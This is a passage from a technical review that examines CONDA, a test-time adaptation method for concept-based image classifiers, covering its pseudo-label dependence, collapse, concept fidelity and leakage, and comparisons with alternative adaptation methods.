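The small gains under corruption are uncertain. On CIFAR-10-C, the example-image classifier gained 1.8 points, with error margins of 1.7 points before adaptation and 1.5 after. These margins probably include differences between the 15 kinds of corruption, since the zero-shot predictor, which is deterministic, has a margin of 15.9 points. The gain may be more certain than the margins suggest because the same corruptions appear before and after adaptation, but Choi and colleagues give no margin for the gain itself.

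Camelyon17 is a weak test for a different reason. The unadapted classifier with the example-image bank scored 89.1% on slides from the source hospitals and 89.7% on slides from the new one, so there was no drop for adaptation to reverse. The linear classifier also scored higher on the new hospital's slides.

### Adapted classifiers end up close to their pseudo-labellers

Before adaptation, the three Waterbirds classifiers scored between 32% and 46%. Afterwards they scored between 60.7% and 62.7%, close to the zero-shot predictor's 61.1%. Their accuracy on the worst class also converged, to between 41.9% and 44.0%, compared with 42.5% for the zero-shot predictor. On MetaShift, all three adapted classifiers scored within one point of the zero-shot predictor. In 14 of the 15 cases, adapted accuracy was within 2.5 points of the better of the two pseudo-labelling models.

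This suggests that adaptation mostly trains the classifier to imitate the models that label its data, which would also explain the losses in accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, the classifier with the unnamed bank started at 89.8%, above the linear classifier's 84.1%, and adaptation lowered it to 85.1%. In all 15 cases, adaptation raised accuracy if the better pseudo-labelling model was more accurate than the unadapted classifier, and lowered it if that model was less accurate.

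The same rule held when the backbone was poorly chosen. On Camelyon17, Choi and colleagues replaced BiomedCLIP with MedCLIP, a model for chest X-rays, and the linear classifier's accuracy fell to 68.4%. Adaptation then raised accuracy from 67.4% to 67.6% with the example-image bank and from 66.3% to 67.1% with the language-model bank, but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.0% with the unnamed bank.

That last result also counts against pure imitation, because the adapted classifier stayed almost 18 points above the linear one. The same happened on CIFAR-100-C, where the classifier with the unnamed bank lost only 1.5 points although the linear classifier was 17 points worse. Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that two models make the same mistakes. Counting the images on which the adapted classifier agrees with its pseudo-labels would settle the question, but Choi and colleagues report only accuracies.

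They attribute the losses to pseudo-labels from models that were less accurate than the classifier being adapted. Using the classifier's own predictions as pseudo-labels would have avoided this problem, but shifts often make those predictions unreliable. On Waterbirds with the example-image bank, about two thirds of the predictions would have been wrong. On CIFAR-10-C with the unnamed bank, however, they were the most accurate labels available.

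Matching a model that works directly on the features can still be worthwhile, because the adapted classifier also shows how much each concept contributed to the prediction. Choi and colleagues describe matching it as their goal. On Waterbirds, however, this goal is undemanding. Before adaptation, the classifier with the example-image bank had 32% accuracy on a two-class task. Reversing every answer would have given 68% accuracy overall and about 64% on the worst class, compared with 60.7% and 43% after adaptation.

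Reversing the answers requires only a change of sign in the final layer's weights and biases. The original concept bank can therefore support a final layer that beats CONDA's result, and the limit is the training signal. Someone has to check a few labels to know that the answers need reversing. If the classifier is right for one image in three, about 95% of samples of 25 labelled photographs would show that most of its answers are wrong. The reversed classifier's accuracy on the original backgrounds would be only about 2%.

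### Updating one layer at a time

Choi and colleagues also tested each of CONDA's updates separately. On the corrupted CIFAR images and Camelyon17, updating only the concept layer gave higher accuracy than the full procedure. On Waterbirds and MetaShift, updating only the concept layer had little effect, while updating only the final layer matched or beat the full procedure. They conclude that the best layer to update depends on the type of shift, as Lee and colleagues found for ordinary networks.

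It is unclear which classifiers this comparison describes. According to the text, they use Yeh and colleagues' bank of unnamed concepts, but according to the chart's caption, they use Yuksekgonul and colleagues' bank, which is built from example images. The 2024 version by Choi and colleagues has the same contradiction, and their conference poster doesn't resolve it.

The meaning of the result depends on which concept bank was used. With the example-image bank, the full procedure gained 1.8 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.5 on Camelyon17, so any update that beat it also improved on the unadapted classifier. With the unnamed bank, the full procedure lost 4.6 and 2.5 points, so a concept-layer update could have beaten it by losing fewer points and might still have been worse than no adaptation. The description of concept-score alignment as crucial to "performance improvement" fits the example-image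 bank better. The choice of bank matters less under changed backgrounds, because the full procedure helped with both.

Differences in settings also complicate the comparison. The Frobenius penalty was 25 times as strong on Waterbirds as on CIFAR and 50 times as strong on MetaShift, and the optimisers differed. As calculated earlier, the MetaShift settings kept the concept bank within one gradient step of its source values, so the update may have had little effect under any kind of shift. The minimal effect of updating the concept layer under changed backgrounds therefore depends partly on the penalty, and the same update did serious harm on Waterbirds when the penalty was weak.

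The two updates also have different objectives, and only the concept layer's objective uses the stored source statistics. Under noise, these statistics describe what the concept scores should be. Alignment can therefore correct some images with wrong pseudo-labels, because they share the concept vectors with correctly labelled images. The final layer and the residual concepts have no such reference, and training them on the pseudo-labels could undo part of the correction. This would explain why the full procedure did worse than alignment alone. When the backgrounds change, the source statistics are the wrong target, so an update that ignores them has an advantage.

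On this reading, the choice of objective and the choice of layer explain the results equally well. Choi and colleagues did not train the concept layer to predict the pseudo-labels with the same loss as the final layer, which would help separate the two explanations. The algebra above showed that the concept layer can represent any linear classifier that the final layer can, so nothing in the model would prevent it from fitting the same labels.

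### Better labels and perfect labels

To find out how much the pseudo-labels limit CONDA, Choi and colleagues tried two replacements for them, using the example-image bank. One is a refinement that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022. It makes slightly altered copies of the target images by cropping, flipping or changing the colours, and labels each image by a vote among its nearest neighbours in feature space. Choi and colleagues applied the vote to the linear classifier's predictions and combined the result with the zero-shot predictor as before. The other replacement is the true label of every target image. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

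| Target data | Standard pseudo-labels | Refined pseudo-labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 84.38 | 90.06 | 96.37 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 53.88 | 61.25 | 97.31 |
| Waterbirds | 60.69 | 62.77 | 95.39 |
| MetaShift | 93.69 | 94.07 | 100.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 91.20 | 93.19 | 94.82 |

The refinement added 5.7 points on CIFAR-10-C and 7.4 on CIFAR-100-C, several times the gain from adaptation alone with standard labels on those datasets. It also raised accuracy on the worst CIFAR-100-C class from 2.6% to 10.3%. Choi and colleagues point out that the altered copies resemble low-level shifts, so the method encourages predictions that stay the same under such shifts.

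The refinement added only 2.1 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on MetaShift. Voting removes scattered errors but not errors that similar images share. For example, cropping or recolouring a picture of a duck in a forest leaves the forest in place, and the picture's nearest neighbours may also show forests. Every forest bird in the target set is a waterbird, so if the linear classifier mistakes most of these neighbours for landbirds, the vote will be wrong.

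Choi and colleagues call the results with true labels an empirical upper bound, but CONDA was scored on the same images whose labels it had just trained on. The scores also depend on the number of training steps and the learning rate. On MetaShift, with 50 steps per update and a learning rate of 0.1, CONDA reproduced every true label. On Camelyon17, with 20 steps and a rate of 0.01, it reached 94.8%, slightly below the 95.0% of the unadapted classifier with the unnamed bank. The bank of colours and textures may also have limited accuracy there. A more informative test would adapt to one batch with true labels and then measure accuracy on the next batch before adapting to it, to show how much of the correction carries over to new images.

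### Noise and a new background together

The clearest failures occurred when Choi and colleagues added random noise at severity five to the MetaShift photographs. The table gives percentages for two of the concept banks. In this test, the procedure left out the residual concepts.

| Layers updated | Example-image bank, average | Example-image bank, worst class | Unnamed bank, average | Unnamed bank, worst class |
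|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 71.2 |
| Concept layer | 62.0 | 27.9 | 83.4 | 70.0 |
| Final layer | 71.3 | 47.6 | 74.9 | 51.2 |
| Both | 67.6 | 39.8 | 69.0 | 40.0 |

Choi and colleagues attribute the losses to poor pseudo-labels. The noise cut the zero-shot predictor's accuracy from 94.7% to 70.5%, and the linear classifier reached 83.5%. Both were less accurate than the unadapted classifiers, so adaptation relied on pseudo-labels from worse models. The researchers expect stronger backbones and better pseudo-labels to reduce the problem.

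This explains the updates to the final layer well, since they brought the classifier with the example-image bank close to the zero-shot predictor's accuracy. It is less clear why the classifier ended up close to the zero-shot predictor when the linear classifier was 13 points more accurate. CONDA takes each label from whichever of these two predictors is more confident, but their confidence scores may not be on the same scale, and a predictor can remain confident when noise makes it wrong. Choi and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the combined labels.

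Poor pseudo-labels do not fully explain the results of updating the concept layer. With the example-image bank, these updates lowered accuracy to 62.0%, well below that of both pseudo-labelling models. With the unnamed bank, they changed accuracy by only 0.6 points, within the margin of error. The pseudo-labels come from the backbone, not the concept bank, so they were equally good in both cases. The difference must therefore come from the bank or the alignment. For example, the source statistics may have described one set of concept scores less well, or the new background may have directly changed concepts such as furniture.

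The ranking of the layers also depends on the bank. Updating the final layer did less harm than updating the concept layer with the example-image bank, but much more harm with the unnamed bank. So for this mixed shift, knowing what has changed in the pictures would not be enough to choose which layer to update.

Oddly, the unadapted baseline classifier with the example-image bank scored higher on the noisy photographs (89.0%) than on the clean ones (84.5%), as did the linear classifier (83.5% and 80.4%). The paper does not comment on this, but noise may have hidden misleading details of the background, or the two experiments may have differed in some other way.

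### An outside test, mostly unsuccessful

Only one other group appears to have published results for CONDA. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used it as a baseline in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* for their own method, which trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together. They tested on images of birds, handwritten or printed digits, and skin conditions on different skin tones. The table gives their accuracies in per cent. The unadapted classifier is a post-hoc model of the kind that Yuksekgonul and colleagues developed.

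| Task | Zero-shot predictor | Unadapted | CONDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 2 classes | 59.27 | 53.08 | 70.23 |
| Waterbirds, 200 species | 1.93 | 28.99 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary bird photographs to Waterbirds, 200 species | 2.11 | 34.60 | 0.43 |
| Digits, MNIST to MNIST-M | 11.60 | 29.66 | 9.75 |
| Digits, SVHN to MNIST | 13.16 | 21.32 | 9.80 |
| Digits, MNIST to USPS | 13.15 | 15.55 | 17.89 |
| Skin types I–II to III–IV | 69.84 | 72.13 | 13.12 |
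| Skin types III–IV to V–VI | 72.50 | 72.64 | 14.58 |
| Skin types III–IV to I–II | 72.50 | 72.64 | 14.58 |

Results on the two-class bird task confirm that CONDA can help when the backgrounds are swapped. Xu and colleagues used the same backbone and the same method of building the target set as Choi and colleagues, but their classifier started from a much higher accuracy and gained 17 points instead of 29. Part of the difference may come from how they measured accuracy. Landbirds make up 2,255 of the 2,897 target images, so a classifier that always answered "landbird" would get 78% of them right. If the worst class was waterbirds, the adapted classifier of Choi and colleagues got about 70.5% of all the images right, close to the 70.2% that Xu and colleagues report. The same conversion gives at most 34% for Choi and colleagues' unadapted classifier, so it doesn't explain why Xu and colleagues'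 classifier started at 53%.

In seven of the other eight tasks, CONDA was much worse than no adaptation. In the digit tasks, the adapted classifier had almost certainly come to answer "zero" for every image. Zeros make up 980 of MNIST's 10,000 test images and 359 of USPS's 2,007, and these proportions exactly match CONDA's accuracies of 9.80% and 17.89%. The apparent gain on USPS therefore comes from the same failure. Xu and colleagues got identical scores with three different sets of concepts and no variation between runs, which fits this explanation. The skin results don't vary between runs either.

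Xu and colleagues call CONDA's effectiveness inconsistent and consider it less robust than the unadapted classifier. But their experiments don't show whether the method itself or the way they applied it caused the poor results. Their zero-shot predictor scored about 2% on bird species and 13% on MNIST, which is surprisingly low for CLIP, so the class names in the prompts may have been unsuitable and the pseudo-labels nearly useless. They list the training settings for their own method but not for CONDA. The zero-shot predictor, the unadapted classifier and CONDA each have identical results on two of the three skin tasks, although the target images differ, so one of these rows is probably a copying error.

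The 200 bird species have too few source images per class to compute the inverse covariance matrix that alignment needs. The standard dataset has about 30 training photographs per species, while a typical concept bank for birds has 112 concepts. The published version of CONDA therefore cannot run on this data, and any workaround, such as adding a constant to the variances, changes the distances that alignment uses.

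### Collapse to a few classes

Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, study this kind of collapse in ordinary networks. They measure it by the effective number of classes,

C_eff = exp(−Σ p̄_c log p̄_c)

where p̄_c is the average probability of class c over recent pseudo-labels. The value equals the number of classes if the labels use all of them equally, and 1 if every label is the same.

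Faster updates made collapse more likely in these tests. When Tent ran on severely corrupted ImageNet images at three learning rates, the error was 67.5% at the lowest rate. At the two higher rates it was 88.3% and 95.9%, and the network collapsed in every run. On clean images afterwards, the error was 32.9% at the lowest rate and more than 97% at the others. With a different method, on a stream in which 50 of the 1,000 classes dominated, the network collapsed in two of three runs at the highest update speed and in none at the lowest.

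They attribute collapse to feedback from the network's own early mistakes. Such feedback cannot explain the digit results, because CONDA's pseudo-labels come from frozen models. Labels that already favour one class, or steps too large for the data, could still push a concept-based classifier towards collapse. A high learning rate is a plausible cause, since CONDA's published rates range from 0.01 to 0.1 and Xu and colleagues had to choose a rate for data on which nobody had tested CONDA.

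On the noisy MetaShift photographs, the predictions of the classifier with the example-image bank partly collapsed toward one class. After the update to the concept layer, it got 27.9% of one class right and about 96% of the other. Assuming equal numbers of cats and dogs, it gave the same answer for 84% of the images, and the effective number of classes, calculated from its predictions, fell from 1.99 to 1.55. Someone running CONDA could calculate this number without labels and stop adapting when it drops. However, Amar and Lindenbaum note that a drop can be correct when the new data contain fewer classes.

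The measure would have missed the failure on Waterbirds. Two thirds of the unadapted classifier's answers there were wrong, but it predicted both classes often enough to give an effective number of classes above 1.9 out of 2.

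## Whether an adapted concept keeps its meaning

A "water" score has high concept fidelity if it is high for pictures that show water and low for pictures that don't. To measure this, people can label which pictures show water and then compute the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a random picture with water scores higher than a random picture without it. The AUC is 100% if the score separates the two groups perfectly and 50% if the score is random.

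High class accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) compared several concept-based models on 200 bird species, with no shift in the data. A standard bottleneck model and a post-hoc model of the kind Yuksekgonul and colleagues developed had similar class accuracy (71.0% and 69.0%), but the average AUC of their concepts was 89.8% for the standard model and 63.2% for the post-hoc one. CONDA's example-image banks use the post-hoc method, so some of their concept scores may match the concept names poorly even before adaptation.

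As the earlier example with noise showed, keeping a concept vector close to its original position doesn't guarantee fidelity either. An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. For example, "waterbird, because of the water" looks sensible even if the water score responds to the duck's feet instead of the lake.

Faithful concept scores help people notice a model's mistakes. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked participants to identify fraudulent emails with a model's help. When the model was wrong, participants who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw its six concepts but could not change them. If adaptation makes the concept scores follow the predicted class, a wrong answer will come with concepts that seem to support it, and seeing them could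 stop helping people notice the mistake.

### Class information in concept scores

Leakage means that a concept score contains information about the class beyond the concept itself. For example, if ducks on lakes score 0.9 on "water" and sparrows over the same lakes score 0.7, the final layer can use the difference to recognise ducks, although both pictures show water. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, list several proposed causes, including bottlenecks that are too small and entangled concepts. They also describe a test in which researchers masked the part of an image showing a concept. The models still produced values for the hidden concept, and those values must have come from the rest of the image.

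Adapting the concept layer to pseudo-labels could increase leakage. CONDA's alignment loss compares each image's concept scores with the source average for its pseudo-labelled class, whatever concepts the image contains, so the loss is lower when scores depend on the class. Suppose the "water" score is perfect before adaptation, every pseudo-label is correct, and the source averages for this score are 0.8 for waterbirds and 0.2 for landbirds. The table shows the scores of four pictures if alignment moves them halfway or all the way to these averages.

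| Picture | Before | Halfway | Fully aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Duck in a forest | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Sparrow over a lake | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sparrow in a forest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUC for water | 100% | 87.5% | 50% |
| AUC for "waterbird" | 50% | 87.5% | 100% |

Halfway through alignment, the score predicts the bird as well as it predicts the water. After full alignment, it contains no information about water.

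As the algebra above showed, the concept layer can make this change, and the loss includes no concept labels that would penalize it.

With the published settings for Waterbirds and MetaShift, however, the Frobenius penalty keeps the concept bank close to its source values, which leaves little room for new leakage. The CIFAR settings let it change more. The source averages are reasonable targets for noisy images, but individual images differ from them. For example, adaptation would pull the "whiskers" score of a cat photographed from behind towards the average for cats.

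The leaked information also depends on the pseudo-labels. On Waterbirds, the two predictors that supply these labels are often wrong, so scores that followed the labels would reflect many of the predictors' mistakes.

Updating the final layer cannot add leakage to the named concepts, because it does not change their scores, but it can give more weight to scores that already leak. The argument shows that alignment can increase leakage, but not how much it did in CONDA's experiments.

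### CONDA's explanations after adaptation

Choi and colleagues chart the concepts with the largest positive weights for each class to examine how adaptation changes the explanations. Before adaptation on Waterbirds, land concepts contribute positively to "landbird" but not to "waterbird", and water concepts do the reverse. After adaptation, land concepts contribute positively to "waterbird".

The new weights accurately describe the target data, but they also encode a new spurious rule that will fail on other photographs. They show how the classifier works now, but finding out whether it will keep working requires testing it on mixed backgrounds.

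The charts leave out negative weights, so they do not show how much the classifier relies on the new rule. With two classes, a concept affects the prediction only through the difference between its two weights. If "forest" has a weight of 0.3 for "waterbird" and 0.5 for "landbird", it contributes positively to both classes but counts as evidence for a landbird.

The MetaShift results raise the same issue. Before adaptation, the concepts that contribute most to "cat" are mainly household objects, and they do not contribute positively to "dog". After adaptation, bed-related concepts matter less, and shelf-related concepts contribute to both classes. If the shelf-related concepts have equal weights for "cat" and "dog", they do not affect the prediction, which would be sensible because both animals appear with shelves in the target data.

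On Waterbirds, CONDA appears to have learned the new rule only partly, because the adapted classifier averaged 61% accuracy. Every target picture of a bird on land shows a waterbird, so a classifier that scored "land" accurately and applied the rule consistently would get almost every picture right.

Choi and colleagues compare the change to a person correcting the model's concepts. But volunteers in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' user study removed misleading concepts, whereas CONDA gave the land concepts a new positive role. Removing a misleading concept also protects the model if the backgrounds change again.

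### Automatic names for new concepts

The original concept bank in this example had no concepts related to birds. CONDA added five residual concepts, and an automatic method labeled three of them "feathers", "wings" and "beak". Choi and colleagues conclude that residual concepts can capture what the original bank missed.

The naming method is a modified version of CLIP-Dissect, which labels the parts of a network with words. It has four steps:

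1. Collect candidate words from ConceptNet, an open database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers", and add the names in the original bank. For Waterbirds, the search terms were "bird", "water" and "land".
2. Use CLIP to rate how well each word matches each target photograph.
3. For each word, compute the cosine similarity between these ratings and the concept's scores across all the photographs.
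4. Give the concept the most similar word as its name if the similarity is above 0.8.

This threshold is easier to pass than it looks, because the method does not subtract the averages before comparing. Suppose a concept's scores have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and CLIP gives some word the same positive rating for every photograph. The ratings contain no information about how the photographs differ, yet the similarity is

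0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.95

Such a word passes whenever the standard deviation of the scores is less than three quarters of their mean. Subtracting the means first would solve this problem, and Javadi and colleagues do this when they compare concept scores.

The three names suggest that the new vectors relate to the bird and not the background, but they don't identify the missing information. All birds have feathers, wings and a beak, so these concepts, taken literally, can't distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. The vectors might represent something more specific, such as the shape of the beak, or they might respond to how clearly the bird is visible.

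The residual concepts matched their names best when there were four of them, but accuracy was highest with five. Choi and colleagues suggest monitoring both measures to decide when to stop adding concepts. A deployer could calculate the name similarity without labels, but would need the true classes to measure the gain in accuracy.

Name similarity compares one model's output with another's ratings, so it can be high when both models make the same mistake. It cannot replace concept accuracy measured against human labels, which Choi and colleagues do not report either before or after adaptation.

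### Birds with one attribute changed

A model that recognises a blue jay can infer that the bird has a blue crown without using the part of the image that shows the crown. Ordinary photographs would not reveal this, because real blue jays have blue crowns. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses generated images of birds with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

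Image generators often ignore such unusual requests, so Bader and colleagues generated two images in parallel from the same random noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps, the method averaged the generator's noise predictions for the two images wherever they were similar, which helped transfer the yellow crown to the jay. It then gradually separated the images.

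They made 500 images of each combination of species and attribute. A vision-language model checked the attribute, and they kept the 50 images for which the model's confidence was highest. People then checked samples and removed unreliable combinations. The final benchmark has 38,400 images of 33 species, with 32 replacement attributes.

People identified the new attribute 94.0% of the time. The table gives percentages for four of the ten concept-based models tested. Its last column averages the two before it.

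| Model | Attribute accuracy, ordinary photographs | New attribute detected | Removed attribute judged absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, layers trained separately | 95.9 | 40.8 | 51.6 | 46 |
| Bottleneck, layers trained together | 96.1 | 34.3 | 54.0 | 44 |
| Separate model for each concept | 78.3 | 0.4 | 100.0 | 50 |
| Concept embedding model | 77.9 | 45.7 | 87.2 | 66 |

All ten models detected the new attribute in fewer than half of the images. Bader and colleagues call this worse than chance and conclude that the models infer concepts from the species. However, comparing the detection rate with 50% is misleading for models that rarely predict that an attribute is present. A model that always answered "absent" would detect no new attributes but would be right about every removed one, so its average accuracy across the two cases would be 50%.

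By that standard, the concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number, detects some of the changes, but the two ordinary bottleneck models do not. They still predicted the removed attribute in almost half of the images, as expected if they infer it from the species.

Bader and colleagues also tested the version of CLIP that CONDA uses for Waterbirds. For each image, the model chose from a group of descriptions, such as different crown colours. It chose the new attribute 45.5% of the time and the removed one 26.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for each by chance. Some concepts in a bank made from CLIP's text vectors may therefore depend partly on the species even before adaptation.

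None of these models adapted to the new images. The benchmark could still help test adaptation, because a concept layer that learned to predict the attributes typical of a class would probably predict removed attributes more often than it did before adaptation.

### Stable concepts and faithful concepts

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, insert a concept layer into an image generator and switch a chosen number of its concepts between present and absent. For comparison, they add noise to the generator's input, which alters the image gradually without targeting particular concepts. A standard ResNet-50 and a post-hoc concept-based model with the same backbone classify the images from before and after each change.

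On bird images, the concept-based model's predictions changed more often than the standard model's at every strength of both kinds of change. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference with five switched concepts remained statistically significant. On RIVAL-10, which has ten everyday classes and 18 annotated attributes, both models' predictions almost never changed. The number of concepts that changed in the generator was a poor guide to how often predictions changed, and the distance that the classifier's own concept scores moved was a better one.

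The distance measure combines the movement of all the scores, so it shows how stable they are but not whether the right ones moved. If the generator turns a bird's wings from brown to blue, a faithful "blue wings" score has to rise, and the correct species may change too. The same generator could be used to test fidelity by switching one concept at a time and checking that the matching score changes while the others stay roughly the same.

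### Human corrections that stop working

People can correct concept scores by hand, but these corrections can be less effective on unfamiliar images if the model has leakage, meaning that it passes extra information from the image to the final layer alongside the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this problem leakage poisoning. In a concept embedding model, for example, correcting "webbed feet" selects the vector for "present", but that vector also contains other details of the image. If noise has distorted those details, the final layer can still misclassify the image after a person has corrected every concept.

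One experiment replaced up to 10% of each image with extreme values and then corrected randomly chosen concepts. On CIFAR-10, with every concept corrected, the concept embedding model was 90.6% accurate on clean images but 75.3% accurate on noisy ones. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was 89.3% accurate on both, because the corrections replaced everything its final layer received.

Leakage poisoning could also affect CONDA. Each named concept has a single-number score, so correcting the score removes any information leaked into it. But the correction does not change what the residual concepts add to the class scores. If the corrected concepts favour "waterbird" by 1.2 points and the residual concepts favour "landbird" by 1.5, the model still predicts "landbird". The residual concepts are trained on the target images, so those images are not out of distribution for them, but the training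 also uses wrong pseudo-labels, and the data may change again.

Corrections can also fail because the final layer uses faithful scores wrongly. Suppose the adapted layer treats land as evidence for a waterbird. If a person correctly raises the "land" score for an image of a sparrow on grass, the prediction moves towards "waterbird". So a correction that makes the prediction worse does not prove that the concept has lost its meaning.

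### Measuring fidelity before and after adaptation

A sufficient test would compare concept scores with human labels for individual images, before and after adaptation. Many experiments on birds instead use one list of attributes per species, set by majority vote. With those labels, a model could get every concept right just by recognising the species, so the test would not detect leakage.

Labels for individual images are harder to get right. Bader and colleagues found that when the species lists marked an attribute as present, the individual labels in the standard bird dataset agreed only 57.5% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from hidden body parts or real differences between birds, but Bader and colleagues also cite earlier criticism of labelling errors. In their own benchmark, people judged 98.9% of the attribute labels correct.

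With reliable labels, one comparison would hold the kind of bird fixed and check whether pictures with water score higher on "water". Another would hold the background fixed and check whether the score still separates waterbirds from landbirds. For the four pictures of ducks and sparrows, the AUC values are:

| Comparison | Before | Halfway | Fully aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water or no water, same kind of bird | 100% | 100% | 50% |
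| Waterbird or landbird, same background | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A fall in the top row means the score has lost information about water, and a rise in the bottom row means it has gained information about the bird. Halfway through alignment, only the bottom row shows a problem. In real photographs, ducks may have more water around them than sparrows do, so the bottom row might not start at exactly 50%. The change during adaptation is therefore more informative than the final value.

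Neither comparison is possible for "water" in CONDA's swapped Waterbirds images, because every waterbird is on land and every landbird is on water. The version that Lee and colleagues used contains all four combinations of bird and background. Its creators pasted birds from the standard annotated dataset onto chosen backgrounds, so both are already labelled.

As with accuracy, the test should also use images other than those the model has just adapted to. It should include clean source images, because a vector that tracks water in noisy photographs may no longer track it in clean ones.

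## Other repairs, and choosing one when the shift is unknown

CONDA updates both layers from pseudo-labels, so a wrong pseudo-label can damage either layer. Three other methods keep part of the classifier fixed, but each needs data that CONDA doesn't.

### Masking and amplifying concepts

He et al. leave both layers unchanged and multiply each concept score by 0, 1 or 2 before it reaches the final layer. Before deployment, they record the mean and standard deviation of every concept score within each class. They then collect four or eight images per class from the new hospital, with class labels but no concept labels. For each class and concept, they pool the source mean with the new scores and compute the standard deviation of the combined set. If this is at least τ times the source standard deviation, they call the concept "confusing" for that class. They used τ = 1.4 for skin images and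 1.1 for blood cells.

A concept that confuses more than half of the classes gets a multiplier of 0. Other confusing concepts get a multiplier of 2 if they were usually present in source images of the class.

If m is the list of multipliers, the class scores are W(m ⊙ Cφ(x)) + b, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Multiplying a concept score by 2 has the same effect as doubling that concept's weights, so this is a small update to the final layer, with one number per concept. It can remove a concept's effect on the class scores, but it cannot reverse that effect or recover information missing from the concept scores.

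This could work well on swapped backgrounds. In the earlier example, source waterbirds averaged 0.8 on "water" with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a duck in a forest scored 0.2. The "water" score would be misleading for both classes, so its multiplier would be 0, while "webbed feet" would keep its weight. The classifier would then rely only on "webbed feet", which is correct on either background. He et al. did not test this kind of shift.

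The test for confusing concepts becomes less sensitive with more labelled data, because the source mean is only one value in the pool. Suppose every new score falls by the same amount and the spread stays the same. With τ = 1.1, the test detects the fall only if it reaches 1.6 source standard deviations with four images per class, 1.8 with eight, and 4.7 with 100.

The table compares the method with fine-tuning the whole model on a few labelled target images (eight per class for skin, four for blood cells). The F1 score combines the share of a class's images that the model classifies correctly with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

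| Target data and network | Measure | Unadapted | Masking, 4 per class | Masking, 8 per class | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin (DDI), VGG16 | accuracy | 65.7 | 70.3 | 70.4 | 69.7 |
| Skin (DDI), ResNet34 | accuracy | 62.9 | 64.2 | 70.1 | 64.9 |
| Blood cells (RaabinWBC), VGG16 | F1 | 50.1 | 51.6 | 55.1 | 78.3 |
| Blood cells (RaabinWBC), ResNet34 with clinical knowledge | F1 | 10.2 | 22.9 | 24.2 | 75.8 |

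Masking matched or beat fine-tuning on skin images but did far worse on RaabinWBC, whose cells have different stains. In the published conference reviews of He et al., one reviewer cited the last row (22.9 against 75.8) as a sign of limited practical value and still recommended rejection after the authors replied. The other two voted to accept.

According to the reply, fine-tuning had cut the same model's F1 on the source data from 99.7 to 69.9, while masking left it almost unchanged. The reply also reported that correcting concepts by hand still helped after masking but did little or nothing after fine-tuning. Both points matter if the model must keep working at the old hospital. For a model that will be used only at the new one, an F1 of 23 is too low, however well the concepts are preserved.

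### Aligning concepts during training

CUDA, which Xu and colleagues compared with CONDA, trains on source images labelled with classes and concepts, and on unlabelled target images. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict from the concept representation whether an image comes from the source or the target. The concept encoder learns to predict the source concepts while making the discriminator fail.

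Forcing the two sets of concepts to match exactly would be wrong if they really differ. For example, 19% of source birds might be mainly brown but only 17% of target birds. Xu and colleagues therefore cap the encoder's reward at a threshold τ:

min(discriminator loss, τ)

A discriminator that can only guess has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. With τ = log 2, the encoder keeps gaining until no difference between the domains remains. With a lower τ, it stops gaining once the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, has fallen to log 2 − τ. The paper's theorem states that the optimum has exactly this divergence, but a smaller one also reaches the cap, so the threshold allows real differences to remain but does not guarantee that they will.

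The tolerance is also too small for some shifts. If the backgrounds are swapped and the "water" and "webbed feet" scores are accurate, source and target images never have the same combination of scores. The discriminator can then tell them apart every time, and any positive τ rewards the encoder for making the scores less accurate.

CUDA avoided this problem on Waterbirds because its concepts described only the birds, which don't change with the background. Accuracy on the two-class task was 92.9%, against 74.8% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Concept F1 rose much less, from 83.9 to 85.0. CUDA represents each concept with a vector, so some of the gain in class accuracy may come from information that the concept names don't describe. On a digit task where the backgrounds changed from plain to coloured, CUDA raised class accuracy from 49.7% to 95.2% and concept F1 from 72.9 to 97.2,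 which is better evidence that the concepts themselves improved.

### A fixed vocabulary for changing patients

In *Tree of Concepts*, Cho, Li and colleagues (2026) work with tables of patient data instead of images. They first train a shallow decision tree, which sorts patients by a few yes-or-no questions. Each endpoint of the tree becomes a concept with an exact rule, such as "over 60 with high blood pressure". They then freeze the tree and train a small network to predict the endpoint from the patient's data. A linear layer after the network predicts the outcome.

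When data arrive from a new period or age group, both the network and the linear layer train on them, mixed with stored examples from earlier groups. The frozen tree automatically supplies the correct concept for every patient, so the concept predictor's target stays fixed. This target ties each concept to its definition, whereas CONDA's Frobenius penalty only keeps a vector near its old position.

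The method slightly outperformed the best alternative, a set of boosted decision trees that also used stored examples. On a diabetes survey, its F1 was 0.59 on earlier age groups and 0.63 on the current group, compared with 0.55 and 0.61 for the boosted trees. Retraining the tree for each group cut F1 on earlier groups to 0.49. The heart disease results are weaker evidence about concepts because the tree can have at most three of them. That dataset has 180 training patients, and each endpoint needs at least 50.

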